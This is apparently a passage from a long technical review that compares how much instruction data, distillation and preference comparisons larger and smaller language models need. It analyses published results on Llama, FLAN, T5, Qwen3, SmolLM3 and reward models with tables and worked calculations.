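To separate formatting errors from reasoning errors, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o check wrong maths and multihop answers for both. The answers came from the untuned Llama 3 models and from versions tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. A format error meant ignoring the layout of the demonstrations, which break a problem into sub-questions before giving the final answer. A reasoning error meant a faulty step. In maths, GPT-4o also looked for arithmetic slips, and one answer could contain all three kinds of error.

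At both 8B and 70B, format errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

The experiment doesn't show whether a larger model needs fewer examples to pick up a format, because both sizes had picked it up by the first measurement. If the 70B model learned the layout from 10 examples and the 8B model needed 80, the results would look the same. A saving that small would be trivial in practice. The useful savings are in reasoning, where the 8B model is still improving after thousands of examples.

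The statistical support for this is weaker than the correlations suggest. Raghavendra and colleagues report that, for the 8B model, the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning errors very closely (r² of 0.98 on maths and 0.99 on multihop questions) and format errors somewhat less closely (0.93 and 0.83). But each correlation is based on only four amounts of training data. GPT-4o also examined only wrong answers, and most wrong answers to a maths problem contain a wrong step, so the count of reasoning errors was almost certain to follow the total. The drop in format errors after 100 examples is better evidence than the correlations.

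### Which abilities level off early

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) directly compared conversation and school maths as training data in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*. They tuned the first generation of LLaMA at 7B, 13B and 33B separately on three datasets: conversations that people had with ChatGPT and other chatbots, worked solutions to GSM8K problems, and coding exercises. They used each dataset in full and in random samples of a quarter, a sixteenth, a 64th and a 256th.

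The maths columns below show accuracy on GSM8K. The chat columns show scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten.

| Maths solutions | Maths, 7B | Maths, 13B | Maths, 33B | Conversations | Chat, 7B | Chat, 13B | Chat, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 12.7 | 18.4 | 29.2 | 336 | 4.00 | 2.95 | 2.30 |
| 1,720 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 44.6 | 1,344 | 5.11 | 5.24 | 5.99 |
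| 6,883 | 35.9 | 43.0 | 54.6 | 5,378 | 5.61 | 5.66 | 6.17 |
| 27,535 | 43.4 | 48.6 | 56.1 | 21,515 | 5.85 | 6.03 | 6.66 |
| 110,142 | 49.1 | 51.4 | 57.9 | 86,060 | 5.88 | 6.13 | 6.63 |

At every size, most of the improvement in general ability comes by 1,344 conversations, but small gains continue past the roughly one thousand examples where Dong and colleagues say it levels off. The next quadrupling of the data adds half a point at 7B, and the one after that adds half a point at 33B. Only the last quadrupling, to 86,060, adds almost nothing.

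Chat scores level off at similar amounts of data across model sizes, but larger models level off at much higher scores. The 33B model scored 5.99 with 1,344 conversations, while the 7B model scored 5.88 with 86,060. Since 64 times as much data did not make up for the smaller size, there is no rate of trade-off between data and size to calculate within the range tested.

With only 336 conversations, the order of the sizes reversed, and the 33B model did worst. Too little training is a more likely explanation than larger models needing more examples before they behave like assistants at all. Three passes over 336 examples make 63 updates at the batch size of 16 given in the paper's main text, or eight or nine at the batch size of 128 given in its appendix. A 33B model trained only on maths solutions scored 3.18 on MT-Bench, higher than the 33B model trained on the 336 conversations.

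Another of the team's experiments supports the same conclusion. Adding 430 maths solutions and 78 coding exercises to the 336 conversations doubled the 33B model's chat score to 4.58, while the 7B model's rose from 4.00 to 4.11. The added material had little to do with chat, but it gave the model two and a half times as many updates. When model sizes are compared on a few hundred examples, the results can easily reflect the training schedule instead of size.

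Coding results are harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues scored them on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, so each problem counts for 0.6 percentage points. As the training set grew from 78 to 20,022 exercises, the 33B model's score rose steadily from 14.0% to 26.8%, while the 7B model's went from 5.5% to 9.1%, 12.2%, 11.6% and finally 18.4%. The team call the 7B model's curve irregular and suggest that only the larger model could apply what it learned to a different style of problem. That may be right, but the 7B model's only dip, from 12.2% to 11.6%, is a difference of one problem.

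In *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) sorted Chinese demonstrations, checked by human annotators, into ten abilities. They then tuned Chinese-LLaMA at 7B, 13B and 33B on equal numbers of examples from each ability, from 1 per ability to 1,000, or 10,000 in all.

Code generation, biology and history improved with both more data and larger models. Creative writing improved at first and then levelled off, and the team judged 1,000 examples to be enough. Scores for ethics and role-play stayed flat regardless of model size or the amount of data. In general, abilities that depend on academic knowledge responded most to model size.

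Some of these results may reflect the test more than the ability. Song and colleagues scored open-ended tasks such as creative writing and role-play by checking whether a model gave a good reference answer a higher probability than corrupted versions of it, without having the model write anything. One corrupted role-play answer changes "Billie Holiday's jazz music" to "Justin Bieber's jazz music". A model can pass by knowing who sings jazz, and a thousand role-play demonstrations are unlikely to change whether it knows that. A flat score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that tuning cannot improve role-play.

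They also compared the effects of size and data in two newer families, Qwen1.5 and Baichuan2. On logical reasoning, doubling the demonstrations from 2,000 to 4,000 raised the 7B Qwen model's score from 26% to 37%, while the 14B model scored 34% with 2,000. For Baichuan2, the same doubling raised the 7B model's score from 25% to 35%, while the 13B model scored 36% with 2,000. Doubling the model size therefore helped about as much as doubling the data.

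When the task was to continue a novel from its opening, by contrast, extra data did not make up for smaller model size. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 2,000 to 10,000 moved the 7B Qwen model from 53% to 52% and the 7B Baichuan model from 37% to 38%. The larger Qwen and Baichuan models scored 62% and 57% with 2,000 demonstrations.

Each test had about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between the two tasks is too large to be noise. The reasoning questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Both 7B models scored about that after 2,000 demonstrations and well above it after 4,000. Their 10-point gain started from chance level, and doubling the demonstrations again might bring much less.

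Song and colleagues tried to predict which abilities would benefit from larger models without training any. They tuned separate 7B models on 64 examples of each ability and combined two measurements: how high the loss on that ability remained, and how little the ability improved when the model trained on the other abilities. Abilities that scored higher on this combination tended to gain more from size, and the relationship was roughly linear. With ten abilities and adjustable weights on the two measurements, it is fairly easy to find such a relationship, so the rule needs testing on abilities that weren't used to develop it.

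### Early gains and late gains

On maths, Dong and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict the Llama fits. Over the whole range of data, the 7B model gained 36.4 points and the 33B model gained 28.7. The contradiction is confined to the later part of the curve. These are the points added by each quadrupling of the maths data:

| Increase in maths solutions | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
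| 430 to 1,720 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| 1,720 to 6,883 | 13.2 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| 6,883 to 27,535 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 27,535 to 110,142 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Up to 6,883 solutions, the 33B model gained slightly more than the 7B model (25.4 points against 23.2). Raghavendra and colleagues had only 7,500 maths problems, so the two studies agree over the range they share. Beyond 6,883 solutions, the 33B model nearly stopped improving, while the 7B model gained another 13 points. The benchmark's ceiling cannot explain this, since the 33B model still got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

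The content of the additional examples is a better explanation. The 110,142 solutions cover only 7,500 questions, about 15 solutions to each. If the solutions are spread evenly, a random sample of 6,883 covers about 60% of the questions, and a sample of 27,535 covers about 97%. Beyond that point, the models were getting new solutions to questions they had already seen. The 33B model apparently gained little from these. The 7B model may have learned from the variety or simply benefited from four times as many updates. Each example in Raghavendra and colleagues' maths data was a new problem, which could be why the larger model's gains held up there.

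Even so, the larger model's advantage in data efficiency grew at higher scores. To match what the 33B model scored with 430 solutions, the 7B model needed about 3,400, by interpolation between the measured points. That is 8 times as many, or a trade-off rate of 2.5 per doubling of model size. To reach 49.1%, its best score, the 7B model needed all 110,142 solutions, while the 33B model needed about 3,200. This raised the ratio to 34 and the rate to 4.9. The ratio rises because the 7B model's curve flattens, so each further point takes many more examples, while the 33B model reaches the same scores with relatively few.

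In Lin and colleagues' FLAN losses for GPT-2, the rate moved the opposite way, falling from 3.8 to 1.3 as the data grew, and the small model's loss was still dropping quickly at the largest dataset sizes. The direction seems to depend on whether the small model can still make good use of new data, and 15 solutions to the same question give it less to learn from than a varied collection of language tasks.

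More recent models show the same early flattening at the larger size. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) tuned the 7B and 35B versions of Aya 23, Cohere's multilingual model family. Every run used 10,000 English demonstrations, plus between 0 and 5,000 in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. The team tested the models on these five languages and on three others that the tuning data did not include.

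GPT-4o rated answers on general instruction following from 1 to 5, and any answer in the wrong language got a 1. The 7B model averaged 3.64 with English demonstrations only and peaked at 3.88 with 400 examples per additional language. The 35B model averaged 4.26 with English only and peaked at 4.34 with 200 examples per additional language. Its scores for individual languages rose or fell by 0.1 or 0.2 from one dataset size to the next, so its average gain of 0.08 is hard to distinguish from no gain.

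The sizes differed more clearly in maths. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that the 7B model kept improving, relative to its own English score, up to the full 5,000 examples per language, while the 35B model levelled off after 200 to 400. The larger model therefore needed at least ten times fewer multilingual maths examples to reach its plateau.

Both models had already been trained on 10,000 English examples, which had presumably taught them most of what they would learn about answering requests. They mainly still had to carry that behaviour into other languages, and the 35B model did this almost without help. The size of the remaining gap also depends on more than parameter count. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of the smaller Aya model, started at only 2.52 on the same instruction-following test and gained about 0.5. The team think it was pretrained on less multilingual text. A small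 gain for the 35B model may therefore mean only that it had little left to learn from these particular examples.

The 7B and 35B models also differed when the team mixed tasks. Training on instruction following, summarisation and maths together lowered the 7B model's best maths result by 8%, but let the 35B model match its earlier peak of 68% with about 11,000 maths examples instead of 18,000. Dong and colleagues had found a similar difference with their smallest samples, where adding chat and coding data raised the maths score by 2 points at 7B and 7 points at 33B. If larger models can use examples of one task to improve at another, counting only the demonstrations for the second task understates how much data they are using.

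Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) report open-ended chat results for larger datasets in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*. They tuned Qwen models of three sizes on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 demonstrations. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures win rate against a strong reference model and corrects for the model judge's bias toward long answers.

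| Model | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | Gain from first doubling | Gain per doubling after 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.08 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.57 | 7.75 | 8.02 | 1.18 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2 7B | 11.68 | 13.38 | 13.77 | 1.70 | 0.30 |

Gains increased with model size from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, but the smallest model gained most after that. Dong and colleagues' maths results show the same pattern, with larger models making their gains earlier and a smaller one possibly still improving after they have slowed down. It also fits Lin and colleagues' finding that stronger models need fewer examples to get past the flat first stretch of the loss curve.

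The evidence here is weak on its own. The 3B model belongs to a newer generation than the other two, so differences between it and them can't be attributed to size alone. The late gains at 3B and 7B are a few tenths of a point, which a second training run could easily reverse. Wu and colleagues also chose the demonstrations with their own selection method. They divided the pool of examples into regions by subject, one for each example wanted, and took the example they estimated to be most informative from each. A larger selection therefore has narrower regions and includes examples that a smaller one would skip, so the later examples may be less useful than the earlier ones.

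The smallest model remained far behind the others despite its late gains. With 50,000 demonstrations, the 1.5B model scored 4.35, below the 3B model's 6.57 with 10,000. The 3B model's best score was 8.02, while the 7B model reached 11.68 with a fifth of the data.

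## Can more or better instruction data make up for a small model?

When all the models in a family train on the same demonstrations, the larger ones stay ahead. A company may still have to use a small model to save money or to run it on a phone. It can then try to improve that model with more data, more varied data, or answers written by a stronger model. In the first research on whether this works, instruction tuning made small models worse.

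### Forty tasks and an 8B model

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing language datasets as instructions, using ten templates for each, and grouped them into twelve clusters by task type. They called the model tuned on this data FLAN. To test whether tuning on some kinds of task helped with others, they counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had not been tuned on any dataset from the same cluster.

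To study the effect of model size, the team tuned base models with 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters on about 40 tasks. They held out three clusters of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering factual questions from memory, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Tuning substantially raised the average score on these clusters for the 68B and 137B models but lowered it for the models with 8B parameters or fewer.

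Wei and colleagues suggested that learning 40 tasks might fill a small model's capacity and make it worse at other tasks. A large model would have spare capacity and could apply what it had learned about following instructions to new tasks. They offered this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

The choice of test tasks may also have contributed. In commonsense benchmarks, a model often has to finish a sentence or paragraph, which it already learned to do in pretraining. Even at 137B, FLAN beat its untuned base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks. The training schedule could matter too, since all model sizes used the same learning rate and 30,000 updates.

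### Gains in much smaller models

A year later, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) reported gains in much smaller models in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, using a new collection of 1,836 tasks. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) then examined which parts of that recipe mattered in *The Flan Collection*. They took five sizes of T5 (an older Google model family), from under 100M to 11B parameters, and tuned them on random subsets of the tasks, from 8 tasks to the full collection. They tested the models on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects and was not among the tuning tasks.

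MMLU scores kept rising up to the full 1,836 tasks at every model size except the smallest. Even T5-Base, with about 220M parameters, was still improving at that point. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of an 8B model, 1,836 should have exceeded that of T5-Base, which is 36 times smaller.

Capacity may still limit small models, but more mildly. Scores on tasks in the training mix peaked when the mix had around 200 tasks, then fell as the team added more, with smaller drops in the larger models. Each task's share of the mix also shrank, which could explain some of the decline.

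The two experiments are hard to compare directly because their base models and tuning data differ. FLAN's base models predict text from left to right, whereas T5 learned mainly by filling in gaps, with a later stage of next-token training. An untuned T5 is poor at answering prompts, so it has more to gain from tuning. The newer data also included prompts with solved examples, answers with written-out reasoning, and many more tasks.

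The most important difference is probably how the models were tested. The 2022 collection included question answering and natural language inference, two of the three kinds of task that Wei and colleagues had held out. MMLU therefore tested the models on new questions in a familiar format, which are easier than an unfamiliar kind of task. On this evidence alone, small models might generalise to new questions but not to new kinds of task.

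Longpre and colleagues also showed how much the choice of data matters when model size is fixed. They tuned the same 3B T5 model on each of four collections and measured its MMLU accuracy without examples in the prompt, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was 35.6% with one collection, 41.4% with the original FLAN data, 46.1% with a third collection and 50.3% with the 2022 collection.

Much of the improvement required no new labels. One technique, input inversion, reverses existing examples, so a question-answering dataset also trains the model to write questions. Without it, the 3B model's score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. With the full recipe, the model scored slightly higher than a tuned 175B model from Meta, which got 49.1%. Good tuning data can therefore help a small model outperform a much larger one, although Meta's model also had different pretraining, so the result can't be credited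 to tuning alone.

### New tasks and new examples

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct measure of how much task variety can substitute for model size. Its 88 contributors assembled 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition and a few solved examples. The team trained T5 models on up to 757 English tasks and tested them on 119 others from categories absent from training. They scored the models with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

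| Model | Training tasks | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 11B | none | 30.2 |
| GPT-3, 175B | none | 45.0 |
| T5, about 770M | 757 | 48.0 |
| T5, 3B | 128 | 48.4 |
| T5, 3B | 757 | 54.3 |
| T5, 11B | 757 | 62.0 |

The 770M model outscored an untuned T5 fourteen times its size, and even the untuned GPT-3. It is very unlikely that it would have done so well without tuning. Small models can therefore benefit from instruction tuning on unfamiliar kinds of task, contrary to what the FLAN experiment suggested. (The prompts here did include two solved examples of the new task, which FLAN's did not.)

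With 757 tasks, the 770M model also nearly matched a 3B model trained on 128 tasks. Six times as many tasks made up for almost two halvings of model size, or about 2.5 times as many tasks per halving. The rates calculated from Raghavendra and colleagues' Llama results are similar, at 2.1 to 2.8, but they count demonstrations rather than whole tasks.

Adding tasks can make up for a smaller model only until the tasks run out. At 3B, each doubling of the number of tasks added about 2.3 points. If the 770M model improved at the same rate, it would need around 5,000 tasks to match the 3B model trained on 757 tasks, which is more than three times as many as the whole collection contains. The larger model can also use the extra variety, so a small model catches up only with a larger one trained on less varied tasks. Wang and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with model size, which contradicts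 an earlier claim by Xu and colleagues that size hardly matters once there are enough tasks.

Adding examples to existing tasks was much less useful. The 3B model's performance on unseen tasks stopped improving at about 64 examples per task, although the collection has 3,106 per task on average. Across 757 tasks, that is about 48,000 examples, and the millions more in the collection added almost nothing to performance on unseen tasks. Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples only at 3B, so their result does not show whether smaller models need more than 64 per task.

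Training on more tasks teaches a model something different from training on more examples of the same task. Suppose a model trains on sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The first few dozen examples show it how to read the task definition and what an answer should look like. The next thousand make it better at judging film reviews, which doesn't help if it is then tested on correcting grammar. A new task gives it more practice at working out what to do from the instructions, a skill that carries over to other tasks.

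Extra examples become valuable again if the developer knows in advance which tasks the model will be used for. Wang and colleagues trained an 11B model on 1,000 examples of each test task, and it scored 74.3, compared with 62.0 for the 11B model that had not been trained on those tasks. This is also why the maths scores of Raghavendra and colleagues' models kept rising with thousands of maths problems. A small model with one narrow job can therefore benefit from a large, repetitive dataset, while a general assistant needs variety.

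The choice of tasks also matters. Wei and colleagues gained almost nothing from adding the sentiment cluster to FLAN's training mix, while other clusters helped, and Longpre and colleagues warned that adding tasks from one source can eventually stop improving a model. An 11B T5 that another team tuned on instructions in a different style scored only 32.3 on Wang and colleagues' test, barely better than the untuned model. Some of the advantage in the table above therefore comes from practice with the test's instruction format.

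### Copying ChatGPT's answers

By 2023, many developers hoped to avoid building datasets by training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed their models nearly matched ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach with GPT-2 at 1.5B parameters and LLaMA at 7B and 13B. They trained the models on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of conversations that people had posted online.

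About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good. The ratings soon levelled off as the team added data, but they rose with a larger base model.

Accuracy told a different story. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, broad imitation made both LLaMA models worse:

| Tuning data | 7B accuracy | 13B accuracy |
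|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 synthetic factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. On the team's other tests, which covered general knowledge and coding, more imitation data also brought little or no improvement, while scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

The raters were mostly responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% agreement between two separate ChatGPT answers to the same question. The model picked up an authoritative tone even more easily, using it in 57% of answers before tuning and 99% after the first 20 million tokens. In one example, the tuned model compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms in a confident, well-organised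 answer whose explanation was completely wrong. Raters without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that building better base models would help far more than collecting more imitation data. This is convincing for broad knowledge, since a conversation about cooking doesn't teach a model who won the 1988 World Series. But the third row of the table shows that suitable data can make up for size on a specific task. After being tuned on 6,000 targeted questions, the 7B model beat the untuned 13B model. When both were tuned on those questions, the 13B model's lead grew, because it gained 7 points and the 7B model gained 5.

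The drop in accuracy after broad imitation may be partly due to the training settings. Gudibande and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.002, ten times the rate used to pretrain the 3B model in Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025). A rate this far above the usual range for tuning could damage a model's existing knowledge. The rate also climbed over the first 1,000 updates, or roughly 66 million tokens at their batch size. Runs on smaller datasets ended before the rate peaked, so adding data also meant training at a higher rate.

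### How current recipes tune small models

Gudibande and colleagues thought that broadly matching ChatGPT from a weak base model would take an imitation dataset much closer in scale to pretraining data, and they doubted this was worth attempting. Developers of small models have since moved a long way toward datasets of that scale.

Hugging Face pretrained SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens, then trained it for four passes on 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning, much of it generated by DeepSeek's large R1 model. This reasoning dataset was more than 200 times the size of the largest dataset in the ChatGPT experiments. The team then instruction-tuned SmolLM3 with four passes over another 1.8 billion tokens, using Qwen3-32B to generate reasoning examples where they were scarce. For preference tuning on reasoning, they used answers from Qwen3-32B as the preferred responses and answers from a 0.6B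 model as the rejected ones.

Even these figures understate how many demonstrations the model was trained on, because Hugging Face had already mixed instruction and reasoning data into the last stage of pretraining. The line between a base model and a tuned one is therefore less clear than it was for GPT-3 or LLaMA, which makes it harder to count how many examples a model needs.

Heavy tuning also made SmolLM3 worse at handling long documents. Hugging Face traced the decline to the reasoning stage and recovered the lost ability by averaging the tuned model's parameters with those of an earlier checkpoint, with 90% of the weight on the tuned model.

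SmolLM3 did better than older 3B models but generally worse than Qwen3-4B. With extended reasoning, it solved 36.7% of problems on AIME 2025, a maths competition. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores of 36.8% for Qwen's 1.7B model and 65.6% for its 4B model. The teams may have tested their models differently, but a gap of nearly 30 points between a 3B and a 4B model is too large to attribute to size. Qwen3's pretraining used more than three times as many tokens as SmolLM3's, and its tuning used a larger model in a different way.

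The Qwen team put only their largest models through a full four-stage tuning process. They tuned the 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B models by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", either the 32B or 235B model. In the first phase, the student is trained on answers generated by the teacher, as in ordinary instruction tuning. In the second, the student generates its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

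The second phase gets much more information from each prompt. A demonstration supplies one correct token at each position, whereas the teacher supplies a probability for every token in a vocabulary of about 150,000. The student also gets corrections on its own mistakes. The team does not report how many prompts or tokens this process used, and such a number would not be comparable with a count of demonstrations.

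For maths and coding, the team compared distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8B model after the first phase. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME 2025 score from 42.8% to 55.5% in 17,920 GPU hours. Distillation raised it from 42.8% to 65.5% in 1,800 GPU hours. A strong teacher can therefore greatly reduce the training a small model needs, although someone has to train the teacher first.

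The largest available teacher may not always be the best. In experiments with distillation during pretraining, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that larger teachers did not consistently produce better students, and that even a teacher weaker than the student could help. It is unclear whether this carries over to instruction tuning, where researchers continue to refine distillation from large to small models. For example, *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tests a new version on maths, with a 30B Qwen3 model teaching the 1.7B and 4B ones.

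### The gap that remains

The Qwen3 results show how far distillation can take a small model. These are scores with extended reasoning turned on:

| Model | IFEval | MMLU-Redux | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 59.2 | 55.6 | 15.1 | 27.9 | 8.5 |
| 1.7B | 72.5 | 73.9 | 36.8 | 40.1 | 43.1 |
| 4B | 81.9 | 83.7 | 65.6 | 55.9 | 76.6 |
| 8B | 85.0 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 85.8 |
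| 14B | 85.4 | 88.6 | 70.4 | 64.0 | 91.7 |
| 32B (teacher) | 85.0 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 68.4 | 93.8 |
| 235B (teacher) | 83.4 | 92.7 | 81.5 | 71.1 | 95.6 |

MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and Arena-Hard uses a model judge to compare answers to demanding requests.

On IFEval's checkable instructions, the 8B model matches the 32B teacher, and the 4B model is only 3 points behind. But the 4B model trails the teacher by 7 points on knowledge and competition maths, 12.5 on science and 17 on Arena-Hard. Below 4B, the gap is wide on everything, including simple instructions about format and length.

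Tuning narrowed the knowledge gap for some sizes but not for the smallest. On MMLU-Redux, the 4B model trailed the 32B by 10.6 points before tuning and 7.2 after, while the 0.6B model's gap grew from 32.2 points to 35.3. The tests before and after tuning used different prompts, so small changes mean little, but there is no sign that distillation gave the 0.6B model the knowledge it lacked.

Better training can still outweigh a large size difference between models from different families. Qwen3-4B beat a 32B model from the previous Qwen generation, which DeepSeek had tuned on R1's answers, by 16 points on both AIME 2025 and Arena-Hard. Improved pretraining explains part of this lead, but the Qwen team considered the 4B base model comparable only to the older 7B one, so most of the lead probably came from tuning. The 32B model stayed ahead by 4.5 points on MMLU-Redux and 6 on GPQA-Diamond,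 which suggests that knowledge again depended more on size than maths or conversation did.

A later 4B model shows how much room for improvement remained at that size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares the updated Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with the original Qwen3 models, run with extended reasoning turned off. The update beat the original 8B model on all ten text benchmarks. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, it won 43.4% of comparisons, while the original 8B won 15.5% and the original 4B won 9.5%. If the update started from the same base model as the original 4B, as its name suggests, then better tuning improved results more than doubling the model's size did. Model judges can reward style, as they did in the ChatGPT experiments, but the update also scored 62.0% on GPQA, up from 41.7%. Longer answers may account for some of the gains, because they let a model reason even when its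 reasoning mode is off.

Larger models also benefited from newer training. The same report introduces models that handle both images and text. In text-only Arena-Hard comparisons, the 8B model won 46.3%, the 4B won 30.4%, and the 2B won 6.4%. On IFEval, the 8B led the 4B by only 1.4 points.

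## Do larger reward models need fewer preference comparisons?

Preference comparisons, like demonstrations, are expensive. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labellers' time to collect about 64,000 comparisons.

In most studies, a larger reward model reaches a given accuracy with fewer comparisons. Two early estimates imply that each doubling of model size cuts the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 1.4 or 3.1. The Llama experiments with demonstrations gave factors between these, from 2.1 to 2.8. The evidence is mixed on whether larger models gain more from each doubling of comparisons. They seem to gain less when the test is to predict the same labellers' tastes, and more when it requires knowing which answer is correct.

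### How label disagreement limits accuracy

Training fits a reward model's scores to the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. For each comparison, the loss is

loss = −log P(preferred over rejected) = log(1 + e^−(r_preferred − r_rejected))

A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.69 nats, the same as guessing. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. The gradient on the score gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong response, which is 27% when the preferred response scores 1 higher and 73% when it scores 1 lower. Comparisons that a model already predicts correctly and with confidence therefore change it little.

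Suppose that 75% of labellers prefer response A to response B. The average loss on that pair is lowest when A scores 1.1 higher, because the formula then gives A a 75% chance of being preferred. Even with the right scores, the model will disagree with one labeller in four. Neither more comparisons nor more parameters can remove these errors.

The 84% ceiling calculated earlier, for labellers who agree on about 73% of pairs, is the highest possible value. It assumes that labellers split 84% to 16% on every pair, so that two random labellers agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. If labellers are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling falls to 73%, because no model can do better than chance on the evenly split pairs.

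This uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether a reward model has stopped improving because it has reached the highest possible agreement with labellers. On summaries of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7B reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. By the same reasoning, the maximum was somewhere between 67% and 79%, so the model could have been almost at the maximum or about 12 points below it.

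### Two early estimates

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160M to 13B parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

If these gains simply add up, doubling the model size is worth about 1.6 doublings of the data (1.8/1.1), or about 3.1 times as many comparisons. The largest dataset was only eight times the smallest, so the experiment could show this trade-off directly only for models fairly close in size. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added about 3.3 points, less than the gain from doubling the model size twice.

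Larger models also did better on other tests. Moving from 1.3B to 6.7B parameters is 2.4 doublings, which should add about 4.3 points. On the news summaries, accuracy rose by 4.1 points. When the researchers swapped the participants' roles in summaries, the 1.3B model preferred the correct version 92.9% of the time and the 6.7B model 97.2%.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a smaller benefit from size. The Anthropic team trained reward models at seven sizes from 13M to 52B parameters. Their comparisons came from open-ended conversations in which crdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. For this helpfulness data, they fitted the formula

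accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If P increases tenfold, the second term rises by 0.007 × log 10, so log D can fall by 0.007/0.015, or 0.47, times log 10 without changing accuracy. D can therefore shrink by a factor of 10^0.47, or about 2.9. A 52B model with 27,000 comparisons should match the accuracy of a 5.2B model with 80,000. Doubling model size reduces the comparisons needed by a factor of only 1.4. Under Stiennon and colleagues' estimates, ten times the parameters would have the same effect as about 43 times the comparisons.

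The base of the logarithm affects the gain in points but not the trade-off. Bai and colleagues do not state the base in this formula, so the table below assumes natural logarithms, which they use elsewhere in the paper.

| Model size | 20,000 comparisons | 40,000 comparisons | 80,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520M | 66.2% | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| 5.2B | 67.9% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| 52B | 69.5% | 70.5% | 71.5% |

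Each doubling of the comparisons adds about 1.0 point at every model size, close to the 1.1 on Reddit summaries. Doubling the parameters adds only about 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 on Reddit summaries.

The formula gives equal gains at every size because it has no term that lets size change the effect of data. It would have fitted badly if the larger models' curves had been much steeper, but it could easily hide a small difference. An equal gain in points also removes a bigger share of the larger model's avoidable errors. If the highest possible accuracy were 80%, going from 40,000 to 80,000 comparisons would remove 11% of the 52B model's avoidable errors and 8% of the 520M model's.

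Size may have had a smaller effect partly because Bai and colleagues' models had already trained on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training on any from crowdworkers. This extra stage could have taught the small models some of what they would otherwise have lacked. It also means that D excludes a large part of the preference data used to train each model.

The datasets probably account for some of the disagreement. When Bai and colleagues trained on the Reddit summaries, their curves no longer followed a simple trend. Behaviour changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion. They suggested this might be because a 6B model had written the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' models, which run from 160M to 13B, cover that range, so their 1.8 points per doubling could be the average of one steep stretch and some flatter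 ones. If so, the rate of 3.1 is a poor guide to the value of going from, say, 13B to 70B.

Larger reward models were also less sensitive to the mix of comparisons. Bai and colleagues collected separate data on harmlessness, for which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour. They had less of this than helpfulness data, so they tried giving each harmlessness comparison more weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 increased the 13M model's error rate on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the 52B model's by only 1.5%. A developer with a small reward model may therefore have to collect a better-balanced dataset, and a formula with a single D does not capture this need.

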